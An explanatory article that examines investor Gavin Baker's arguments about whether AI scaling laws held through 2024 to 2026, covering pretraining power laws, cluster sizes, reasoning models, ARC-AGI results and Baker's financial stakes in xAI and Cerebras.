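# Gavin Baker on whether AI scaling laws still hold

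## What was the "scaling wall" debate, and where did Baker stand in it?

A scaling law is a measured pattern in which an AI model's error falls predictably as its developers increase the computing power, the data or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Since 2020, AI companies have relied on these patterns to decide how large a model to train and how many chips to buy. In November and December 2024, people argued publicly over whether scaling had hit a "wall". Gavin Baker, the managing partner and chief investment officer of the investment firm Atreides Management, held that it had not, or at least that nobody could yet say that it had. He made this case mostly on podcasts and in posts on X, and used it to forecast how much computing power the industry would need.

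### What a scaling law measures

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. Researchers score the predictions with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%.

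Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper written mostly at OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, in dataset size and in training compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for compute, as Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) reads it from that paper, is 0.050. Writing L for loss and C for compute:

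L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% drop. A loss of 3 falls to 2.67, and the typical probability the model gives the right token rises from 5% to about 7%. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings, or about a million times the compute, which is why Forethought calls the laws proof of poor but predictable scaling.

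A more general version adds a floor, L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats this formula as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because the slope varies between experimental regimes. A straight line on the chart is therefore good evidence about the measured range, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a hundred times more compute.

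Labs paid ten times as much for an 11% drop in loss because loss is not what users care about. By Forethought's figures, GPT-3 used roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 roughly 70 times that of GPT-3. Under the formula, each step should have cut the loss by about 19%, yet users saw a large leap each time. Part of the reason is that loss averages over every token, including many easy ones, while a benchmark question may depend on a few hard ones. Small gains also compound. A model that gets each step of a twenty-step problem right 90% of the time finishes about 12% of such problems; at 95% per step, it finishes 36%. A lower loss can also fail to raise a test score if the model already answers nearly every question correctly. And usefulness depends on price, speed and what customers need, which loss doesn't measure.

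Because of this gap, the power law can hold even if the next model has disappointing benchmark scores or isn't worth its cost.

The scaling laws have also needed correcting. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that as compute grows, most of it should go into a bigger model. By their exponents, as given in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), ten times the compute calls for a model about 5.4 times larger but only 1.9 times the data. Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually known as the Chinchilla paper, concluded from more than 400 trained models that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data and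 beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. Performance still improved predictably with compute, but the earlier rule for dividing compute between model size and data had been wrong. The new rule also required much more text, since a hundredfold increase in compute now called for ten times the data.

### Pretraining, post-training and test-time compute

The 2020 and 2022 scaling laws concern pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but is not yet very good at following instructions or finishing tasks.

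Post-training is the later training that shapes the base model. Developers show it curated examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In mathematics and programming a computer can check the answer, so no human has to judge it. *Scaling Laws*, a report from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), describes rejection sampling, a technique for making training data that uses a lot of compute. A model writes many candidate programs, and the developers test them and keep only those that pass.

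Test-time compute is computing spent while a model answers, for example on a long chain of reasoning. Unlike pretraining, which a lab pays for once, it adds a cost to every question. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this approach prominent, and its scores on competition mathematics rose with both more training and more thinking time. By the end of that year, "scaling" could mean any of three things, and much of the argument that followed came from people using the word in different senses.

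### The wall reports of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information and then Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the newest large models at leading labs had fallen short of hopes. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, reportedly improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. There were similar reports about Google's next Gemini model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus. The labs published neither the loss curves of these models nor the compute used to train them, so outsiders could not compare the results with what a scaling law predicted. The reports were evidence of disappointment inside the labs, but a model can disappoint the people who built it even when its loss matches the scaling law's prediction.

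Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the sceptics their best-known line. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, he predicted that pretraining as we know it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to learn from. The power law could still be true if data ran out. Running out was a natural worry after Chinchilla, whose better training recipe needs data to keep pace with model size.

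Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the November reports on X that there was no wall. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more cautious in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced on 23 December. He granted that the wall was real in a narrow sense, since larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. But he thought the claim was false in a broader sense, because the compute used on a model after training now had to be counted as well.

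Patel and colleagues published the longest reply on 11 December. They said Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that it had scaled as expected. Anthropic then kept it in-house, they said, to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved a great deal while costing about the same to run. If that is right, Anthropic withheld one of the supposed "failures" for economic reasons. But the report does not document the claim, so both sides of the dispute rely on unnamed sources.

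Patel and colleagues also pointed to spending, such as Amazon preparing 400,000 chips for Anthropic at an estimated $6.5 billion, as a sign that the people in charge still believed in scaling. The spending is evidence that they believed in it, but not that they were right. Patel and colleagues' concessions are more informative. They agreed that the best text sources, such as textbooks and documentation, were exhausted, that data was growing more slowly than compute, and that pretraining was getting harder. They hoped for further gains from video, synthetic data (text that models produce) and the two newer kinds of scaling. They compared the moment to the 2000s, when processor clock speeds stopped rising and chip makers turned to multi-core designs for gains. By making that comparison, they conceded a lot to the sceptics on the narrow question of pretraining, because clock speeds did stop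 rising.

### Baker's role and financial interests

Baker is an investor, not an AI researcher. According to Insider Monkey's *Gavin Baker Stock Portfolio*, Baker worked at Fidelity before founding Atreides in 2019, and the firm reported about $14 billion in assets at the end of September 2026. Baker is a regular guest on Patrick O'Shaughnessy's investing podcast, Invest Like the Best, and has followed Nvidia since the turn of the century, according to the official page for the August 2024 episode, *AI, Semiconductors, and the Robotic Frontier*. Baker has also spoken at an event run by the venture firm a16z, and Baker and George (2026), *Is AI a Bubble?*, is a replay of that talk.

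Atreides had a financial interest in the answer. By December 2024 it held a stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was then building some of the largest training clusters in the world. Catenaa's *SpaceX-xAI Deal* (2026) reported that SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI in early February 2026. SpaceX later went public. On 30 June 2026, Atreides held SpaceX shares worth $4.67 billion, about 42% of the portfolio in its regulatory filing, according to Benzinga's *SpaceX Stock Is Everywhere* (2026).

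Atreides was also a venture investor in Cerebras, which makes AI chips and sells fast inference (running finished models for users). Atreides and Fidelity led Cerebras's $1.1 billion funding round in September 2025, at a valuation of $8.1 billion (Cerebras, 2025). Atreides also joined the next round, at a valuation of about $23 billion, which Latham & Watkins (2026) announced in April 2026. The value of Atreides's Nvidia holding more than tripled in the last quarter of 2025, based on the figures in Blarkad's copy of the firm's filing, *Atreides Management, LP* (2026).

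These interests fit Baker's thesis unusually well. He argued both that pretraining would keep improving models and that models would use more compute on each answer. The first would give an edge to a company that builds giant clusters quickly, which was xAI's selling point, and the second would help sell inference hardware.

These holdings don't make Baker's arguments wrong. An investor who believes in scaling will buy the companies that profit from it, so the holdings may follow from the belief. Unlike a commentator, an investor also loses money if he misjudges the technology. But Atreides could also gain from others adopting Baker's view, even if it was wrong. It makes sense to check each claim against evidence from people with no stake in it, and to be most careful with claims that only insiders could verify, such as how many chips a lab had working together.

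### What Baker argued

Baker discussed scaling laws on *Invest Like the Best* in August 2024, before the "wall" debate began. The episode came out a month before o1 and about three months before the press reports. Deciphr AI's *Gavin Baker*, a set of machine-made notes with extracts from the conversation, contains errors (Google's robotics model RT-2 appears as "tensor RT two"), so its exact wording deserves little weight, but the gist is clear enough. Baker described technology leaders who believed that scaling laws would continue, and said that irrefutable evidence would have to wait for a new generation of chips. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, was running late. As an encouraging sign, Baker cited Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who had spoken of seeing early versions of GPT-5 that were still on trend. This was second-hand evidence, and Microsoft was OpenAI's largest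 backer. Baker also said that nobody knew whether synthetic data would go on working, and at another point called the continuation of scaling laws "a big if".

When reports of a scaling wall appeared, Baker said the debate was premature because nobody had new data. Testing a scaling law requires a training run much larger than the last one. According to Baker, that had not happened yet, because no lab had trained a model on more than about 32,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, in a single cluster. Progress in pretraining depended on bigger clusters and newer chips, but post-training and test-time compute could keep models improving in the meantime.

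The power law lends this some support. With an exponent of 0.05, a model trained on two or three times the compute of its predecessor should have a loss only 3% to 5% lower, so a modest improvement is consistent with the law. But "nobody" was too strong, because the labs had their own unpublished results, which the press reports claimed to describe. And if the law was untested at the next scale, it was also unconfirmed there. The August interview, with its "big if", was more even-handed on this point than the slogan that there was no wall.

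Baker returned to the point a year later, in Invest Like the Best's *Gavin Baker* (9 December 2025). By then Google had released Gemini 3, which Baker took as confirmation that pretraining still scaled. Baker said the confirmation mattered because no one knows how or why the scaling laws work. "It's not a law; it's an empirical observation," Baker said, according to Versolexis's unofficial transcript. Baker compared our understanding to that of the ancient Egyptians and Britons, who tracked the sun precisely enough to align monuments such as Stonehenge with it but knew nothing of orbital mechanics, and guessed that perhaps 20% of researchers would object to the comparison. Aktagon's *Gavin Baker on the Evolving AI Landscape* (2025) gives the passage in nearly the same words.

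This is a real concession from somebody with so much invested, and it explains why Baker treated each new frontier model as a test of whether scaling laws still held. If anything, the comparison makes scaling laws look better supported than they are. The builders of Stonehenge were predicting a sunrise that their ancestors had watched every year, whereas a lab that trains on ten times the compute is predicting a result nobody has seen, from a curve whose cause nobody has established.

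## Had pretraining stalled, or was it waiting for bigger clusters?

On the All-In podcast in December 2024, Baker went further than calling the debate premature and said Grok 3 would settle it. By then xAI had gone well past the ceiling of about 32,000 chips, getting 100,000 H100s (the main Hopper chip) to work as one cluster at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, and Grok 3 would be the model trained on that cluster.

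Cluster size did limit training, though less strictly than Baker implied. Tripling the number of chips was too small an increase to settle from public evidence whether pretraining had stalled, and neither Grok 3 nor its rivals were released with the figures needed to test it properly.

### What makes a cluster "coherent"

Baker uses "coherent cluster" to mean, loosely, one in which each chip knows what every other chip is thinking. In practice, the chips have to stay synchronized. Engineers divide them into groups, each holding a full copy of the model. At every training step, each group runs a different batch of text through its copy and computes the gradient, a list of how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. The groups then exchange and average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. No group can start the next step until the exchange is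 over.

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The main stage of training used 128 copies of the model, each spread over 128 chips, and a single slow chip could hold up thousands of others. Each step processed about 16 million tokens.

Distance is one obstacle to making such a system larger. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly at Meta, reports that delays were 30 times as long between chips in different buildings as between chips in the same rack. Engineers therefore keep each copy of the model in one place and exchange only gradients between buildings.

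Failures are the bigger obstacle. Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of Llama 3 training. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. One failed chip can force the whole job to restart from its last saved state. Even so, Meta kept the cluster doing useful training more than 90% of the time.

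With more chips, failures come more often and each restart takes longer. Salpekar and colleagues found that with the usual method, a cluster of 32,000 chips spent 95% to 97% of its time training. At 100,000 chips, they expected a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which would leave 44% of the time for training. At 200,000, the same failure rate per chip would mean a failure every 9 minutes, before the cluster had recovered from the previous one. Their method restarts only the group of chips with the failure while the other groups keep training. On 98,000 chips, this cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

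So 32,000 was a sensible limit to assume in 2024, but it came from a method that engineers could improve.

Google had already found a way to train a model across several data centres. It trained the largest of its first Gemini models this way, using pods of 4,096 TPUs (Google's own AI chips), according to the technical report *Gemini* (2023). For Gemini 2.5, Google linked several pods of 8,960 newer TPUs, again across data centres. Hardware failed several times an hour, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), but the system dropped the faulty chips and carried on, losing tens of seconds each time instead of ten minutes or more. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) puts the share of time spent on useful training at 93%.

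These reports don't give the number of pods, and Baker's figure counted H100s, not TPUs, so the reports can't disprove it. But they show that a lab could enlarge a training run without first building one enormous cluster. OpenAI did this too. *GPT 4.5*, a set of online technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the compute for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster". GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so OpenAI had probably done much of that training by the time Baker said there was no new evidence.

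### How large a step was 100,000 chips?

The size of a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each completes per second, times the length of the run. Labs measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. An H100 can in theory do about 10^15 a second. Meta got 400 trillion out of each chip in Llama 3's main stage, a utilisation of about 40%. Four months is roughly 10.4 million seconds, so for 30,000 chips:

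30,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (1.04 × 10^7) ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters, using the power law's exponent of 0.05. In the last row, a Blackwell chip is assumed to be 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

| Cluster, running for four months | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss, against 30,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 H100s | 1.2 × 10^26 | – |
| 100,000 H100s | 4.1 × 10^26 | 6% lower |
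| 200,000 H100s | 8.3 × 10^26 | 9% lower |
| 100,000 Blackwell chips | 1.0 × 10^27 | 10% lower |

The step that Baker said would settle the matter should have lowered the loss by about 6%, a change that a lab can easily measure. Meta fitted scaling laws to experiments of at most 10^22 FLOP, then used them to forecast its 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP model's score on ARC Challenge, a test of science questions. The forecast extrapolated across nearly four orders of magnitude and was only slightly too low. Meta published this result five months before Baker's podcast appearance, so there was already public evidence that scaling still held for a run on 16,384 chips.

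But outsiders rarely see the loss. They see benchmark scores, which also depend on data, methods and post-training, and improvements in any of these can easily outweigh a 6% change in loss. Grok 3 could have settled the question for xAI's engineers, but hardly for Baker's listeners unless xAI published its loss curve and a forecast made beforehand.

### The tests of February 2025

xAI released Grok 3 in the middle of February 2025, having trained it on 100,000 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks* (2025). xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) put the compute at ten times that of earlier leading models. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute labs use, arrived at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the figure in the table. That is about 22 times its estimate for GPT-4, so against GPT-4 the power law predicts a loss about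 14% lower, a much bigger step than the one from 32,000 chips.

The launch benchmarks put Grok 3 ahead of its rivals on some tests. xAI credited both extensive pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning, which is post-training, so the model might still have scored well even if it had gained nothing from its extra pretraining. Grok 3 proved that a cluster of 100,000 chips could produce a competitive model, but it wasn't a clean test of the scaling law.

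GPT-4.5 was a cleaner case, because OpenAI released it without training it to reason at length. On launch day, Kantrowitz (2025) asked Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, whether the returns from scaling were tailing off. "No, we are seeing the same returns," Chen said in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*. He said that OpenAI had projected the model's performance from all its earlier models, and that GPT-4.5 matched the projection for the next order of magnitude. A comparison with a projection is the right kind of evidence, and Chen had seen the loss curves. But he was also an executive launching a product, and OpenAI didn't publish the projection.

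GPT-4.5's scores were better than GPT-4o's, but not impressively so. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists GPT-4.5 at 38% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, compared with 30.7% for GPT-4o and 61% for deep research, OpenAI's research agent. GPT-4.5 made things up much less often, with a hallucination rate of 0.19 compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o.

Whether that gain was as large as the compute should have produced depends on how much compute OpenAI used. Tootoonchian described the aim as another tenfold increase, which would lower loss by 11% under the power law. Epoch AI's table lists only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute, and marks the figure as low precision. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often estimates compute from benchmark scores, and such an estimate can't show whether the scores were as good as the compute should have produced.

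The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, used Meta's Llama 3 models to make a rough estimate of how much performance improves with compute. Meta had released eight of them, in different sizes, within eight months and using broadly similar methods. Assuming GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, its performance was on the trend or a little above it. The check is ingenious, but it somewhat overstates the effect of compute. OpenAI had nearly two years after GPT-4 to improve its methods, and those improvements should have put GPT-4.5 above the trend expected from compute alone.

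### Why the labs stopped building bigger models

The sceptics' best evidence, which was compatible with the power law still holding, was that the labs themselves seemed to lose interest in larger models. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 a disaster because it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Earlier whole-number GPT generations had each used about 100 times the compute of the last, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5.

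The xAI models supported the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which was still the largest training run it knew of in mid-2026. But testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result".

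One reply is that labs didn't have enough chips. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. If each chip ran as fast as in Llama 3's training, the run would occupy them for nearly five months, while OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. This supports Baker's view that the industry was waiting for hardware, though on this account labs were limited by their total supply of chips, not just by how many they could connect.

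Another explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new reasoning techniques let a lab reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, $2 million of the new post-training on top of $20 million of pretraining matches a model that cost $200 million to pretrain. The reduction varies with the benchmark, but even a threefold one would have been reason enough to put off the next giant run.

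Large models are also expensive to serve, because every answer passes through more parameters. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, which was 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o. These prices fit the view that the model was good but the inference hardware of the day was too slow and costly for it, and that newer chips would fix this. Epoch AI gives this argument less weight, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it, which means training a small, cheap model to imitate it. Anthropic reportedly did something close to this with Claude 3.5 Opus.

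All three replies explain why labs would pause even if the scaling law was sound. They also imply that, for about a year, an extra dollar spent on pretraining bought less than a dollar spent elsewhere, which is much of what an investor would want to know. Even if loss keeps falling as models grow, that doesn't help a company whose bigger model can't compete on price.

### Gemini 3 and Baker's revised account

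Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, wrote on X that the secret was better pretraining and post-training, that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as the team had ever seen, and that there were no walls in sight. A month later Sebastian Borgeaud, who helped lead Gemini 3's pretraining, discussed the same recipe on The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck. According to the notes for the episode, *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025), the story was not "just about adding more compute".

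The Information's *Nvidia Juggles Mixed Messages on Chip Longevity* refers to Sam Altman's concern over Google's advantage in pretraining. This also offers some support, since Altman is a competitor and had no reason to exaggerate that advantage.

Google's researchers said that pretraining was still producing large gains, but they did not attribute those gains to compute. Google published no figure for Gemini 3's training compute, so nobody outside the company can place the model on a scaling curve. Better data or a better architecture could also have produced the jump. Gains from either would be evidence against the idea that pretraining had stalled, but they would not confirm that loss still falls with compute at the old rate.

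Baker read Gemini 3 as such a confirmation. On Invest Like the Best in December 2025, Baker gave a new account of the previous two years (quotations follow Versolexis's transcript). xAI had got 200,000 Hopper chips to work coherently, and "you really can't get more" than that, so pretraining had to wait for the next generation, Blackwell. Blackwell came late because it was hard to install. Data centres had to switch from air to liquid cooling, a rack's weight rose from about 1,000 pounds to 3,000, and its power draw rose from 30 kilowatts to 130. Large deployments had begun only three or four months before the interview. Google had its own newer TPUs and didn't have to wait, so Gemini 3 was "arguably the first test since Hopper came out" of the pretraining scaling law. Baker added that without reasoning models there would have been no progress from mid-2024 until Gemini 3.

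This is hard to reconcile with what Baker said a year earlier, in December 2024, when he treated Grok 3 as the test of scaling. If it was a test and scaling passed, then Gemini 3 wasn't the first, and pretraining did make progress in early 2025. If it wasn't, Baker was wrong to expect an answer from it. The ceiling had also risen from 32,000 chips to 200,000 on the same generation of hardware. And GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o without long reasoning, which is a counterexample to "no progress at all".

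The most charitable reading is that Baker learned from Grok 3's weaknesses as a test. Its step up in cluster size was modest, its reinforcement learning made the result hard to interpret, and by late 2025 it was reasonable to want evidence from a new generation of chips instead. The word "arguably" is consistent with this reading. But a standard strict enough to rule out Grok 3 would also rule out Gemini 3, because Google improved its post-training too and released even less information about compute than xAI had.

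The 200,000 limit deserves some scepticism too. A cluster of that size would have spent all its time recovering under the old restart method, but not under the newer one, and Salpekar and colleagues describe a network that could grow to hundreds of thousands of GPUs across neighbouring buildings. Past some size, buying faster chips is surely easier than synchronising more old ones, and that may be all Baker meant.

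### The Blackwell forecast

Baker then forecast that the first models trained on Blackwell would appear in early 2026, that xAI would have the first because it built data centres fastest, and that the models would be "amazing". The timetable was tight by Baker's own figures. Large deployments had started around August or September 2025, and Baker expected new Blackwell systems to take six to nine months to perform as well as Hopper. Those deployments would therefore reach that level between February and June 2026, although a lab could start training before it had finished tuning.

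The power law also suggests a smaller effect from the chips alone. Replacing 100,000 H100s with 100,000 Blackwells lowers the predicted loss by about 4.5%. Lowering it by 11% takes ten times the compute, which means about four times as many chips as well as faster ones. You did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

Models had improved by mid-2026. In The Transcript Desk's *Gavin Baker on Orbital Compute, TSMC, and Frontier Models*, Baker recalled finding Gemini 3.1 Pro "mind-blowing" when it came out and "intolerable" months later. He judged the labs by how much intelligence they offered at each price. Google had led at every price nine months earlier, he said, but now Anthropic and OpenAI dominated, xAI's Grok 4.3 was the best cheap model of its size, and Gemini 3.1 barely remained competitive. Atreides had a large stake in xAI's parent company by then, so Baker had no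 financial motive to place Grok behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

This fits Baker's forecast on cost quite well. Baker had said that Google would stop being the cheapest producer once Blackwell arrived, and by Baker's own account it did. But the ranking combines a model's quality with the cost of running it, so it can't show how much Blackwell improved pretraining. It also doesn't show whether xAI was the first lab to release a Blackwell-trained model, though if xAI was first, that didn't put it ahead.

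Anthropic's example weakens any claim that the best models had to wait for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In November 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, called Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 the two best models in the world, and reported that most of the hardware for training and running them was Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Blackwell's delay held back the labs that depended on Nvidia, but others could use different chips.

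## Did reasoning models carry AI progress in the meantime?

Baker argued that reasoning models kept AI improving while a lack of chips held back pretraining, and the claim grew stronger over a year. On All-In in December 2024, Baker called test-time compute "a new axis of scaling." Baker's analogy was that a person can answer 2 + 2 quickly but would want a great deal of time to unify physics. A model should likewise do better on a hard question if it can use more computing to answer it.

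By December 2025 there were two new scaling laws, one for reinforcement learning and one for test-time compute. According to Versolexis, Baker said on Invest Like the Best that all progress since October 2024 was "based entirely on these two new scaling laws". On his account, AI would have stalled for about 18 months without reasoning. *Climbing the Scaling Wall*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, quotes that sentence about progress in the same words, so a transcription error is unlikely.

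Reasoning seems to explain most of OpenAI's progress in those months, but it explains less of Google's. The benchmark figures Baker used to illustrate the jump also don't include its cost.

### How a model learns to reason

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several attempts at a problem, each a chain of reasoning, and a program marks the answers right or wrong. Training then makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely and that in the failed ones less likely.

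R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, made 16 attempts at each question during training, according to course slides from Stanford (2026). Its training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the average of the 16. If 4 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before a rescaling step. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. The base model must therefore be able to solve some problems occasionally for this training to help. R1-Zero's answers grew longer as its accuracy rose.

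The internet supplied the text for pretraining, but labs have to build most of these tasks themselves. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a public pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and ended with 21,336 usable tasks. The pipeline kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change and all the failing tests passed after it. OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites, often at about $20,000 each, to train an agent to use them. Progress in reinforcement learning thus depended on data and labour as well as compute.

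### Spending more on each question

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, included two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, an exam for strong high-school mathematicians. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, the other against the compute used to answer. In both, the dots rise in a nearly straight line.

The compute axis is logarithmic, however, so equal distances along it represent equal multiples of compute. If a ten-point gain in accuracy takes ten times the compute, a thirty-point gain takes 1,000 times. OpenAI left the numbers off the axis, so readers can't work out the real multiple.

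A model can use extra compute to think for longer or to try more often. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65% in 10 attempts and 99% in 44. If each attempt has a 1% chance, it takes 459 attempts to reach 99%.

This assumes a perfect checker, which always recognises a right answer. Software tests can come close, but most questions have no comparable test. One substitute is voting, which picks the most common answer and helps only if that answer is right. If 10% of attempts give the right answer and 20% agree on the same wrong one, more attempts make voting more likely to pick the wrong one. Voting raised the score of Minerva, an earlier Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, but according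 to Stanford's slides, such gains flatten before 100 samples.

OpenAI's results show how much selection matters. On AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt, 83% by taking the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% by using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts. A version trained further for programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, whose rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points by choosing its submissions carefully, and would have averaged 156 by choosing at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. It needed no selection strategy in that case because the contest's grader checked the submissions.

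### The jump on ARC-AGI

Baker's main exhibit was a slide about ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. On Baker's account, scores went from 0 to 8% in four years, then from 8% to 95% in three months when OpenAI's first reasoning model came out. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, published these results on puzzles it keeps semi-private:

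| Model | Tested | Score | Time per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 5% | 0.3 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | September 2024 | 14% | 0.3 minutes | – |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% | 4.2 minutes | – |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | 1.3 minutes | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | 13.8 minutes | $4,560 |
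| o3 as released, medium effort | April 2025 | 53% | – | – |

The slow start is about right. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 14% without long reasoning. The first reasoning model raised the score only to 18%. The large jump came about three months later, when a preview of o3 scored as high as 87.5%, or 91.5% on the public puzzles, which is still below 95%.

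OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The best score also cost about $4,560 per puzzle, while people would do the same work for roughly $5. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model that used less computing power per answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium.

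A fairer version of Baker's comparison would be from 5% for GPT-4o to 53% for the released o3, in about eleven months. That is still much faster than progress over the previous four years.

An earlier experiment supports Baker on the value of test-time compute, but suggests that part of the gain didn't need a new kind of model. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and tested them against the worked examples. This method scored 43%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), compared with 5% to 9% when GPT-4o answered directly.

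### Was it "entirely" reasoning?

OpenAI's models are the best evidence for Baker's claim. Kourabi and Patel report that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. If they are right, OpenAI kept up with its rivals during that time on an ageing base model.

But they also report that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains by scaling up pretraining. They estimate that Google probably used less than 5% as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, as it did to pretrain it. A small share of the compute can produce a large share of the improvement, so this estimate doesn't show how much reasoning added. But it does make it hard to believe that better pretraining contributed nothing, and GPT-4.5's gains also suggest that pretraining helped.

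The claim that AI would have stalled is harder to check, because it concerns a world without reasoning models. Baker seems to assume that the labs would otherwise have done the same things. But they put off larger pretraining runs partly because reasoning was a better use of the money. If reasoning had failed, they would probably have put more of their chips and staff into bigger base models. Progress would have been slower and more expensive, but it seems unlikely to have stopped.

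### Do the scaling laws multiply?

Baker's optimism about 2026 also rested on his claim that "all these scaling laws are multiplicative". Labs could now apply reinforcement learning and test-time compute to much better base models, and the gains would compound. If this were literally true, three 20% improvements would produce a total gain of 73% instead of 60%. Baker gave no formula, and test scores couldn't compound for long because they are capped at 100%.

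A looser reading is that a better base model makes the other two methods work better. To see how it could, suppose a new base model raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 10%. The number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success falls from 459 to 44. Training also gets easier, because the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success rises from 15% to 81%, so the model has something to learn from far more often.

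Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found support for this reading in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. As they applied more reinforcement learning to a base model, its performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. A larger base model levelled off at a higher score and needed only a sixth of the smaller model's training compute to overtake it.

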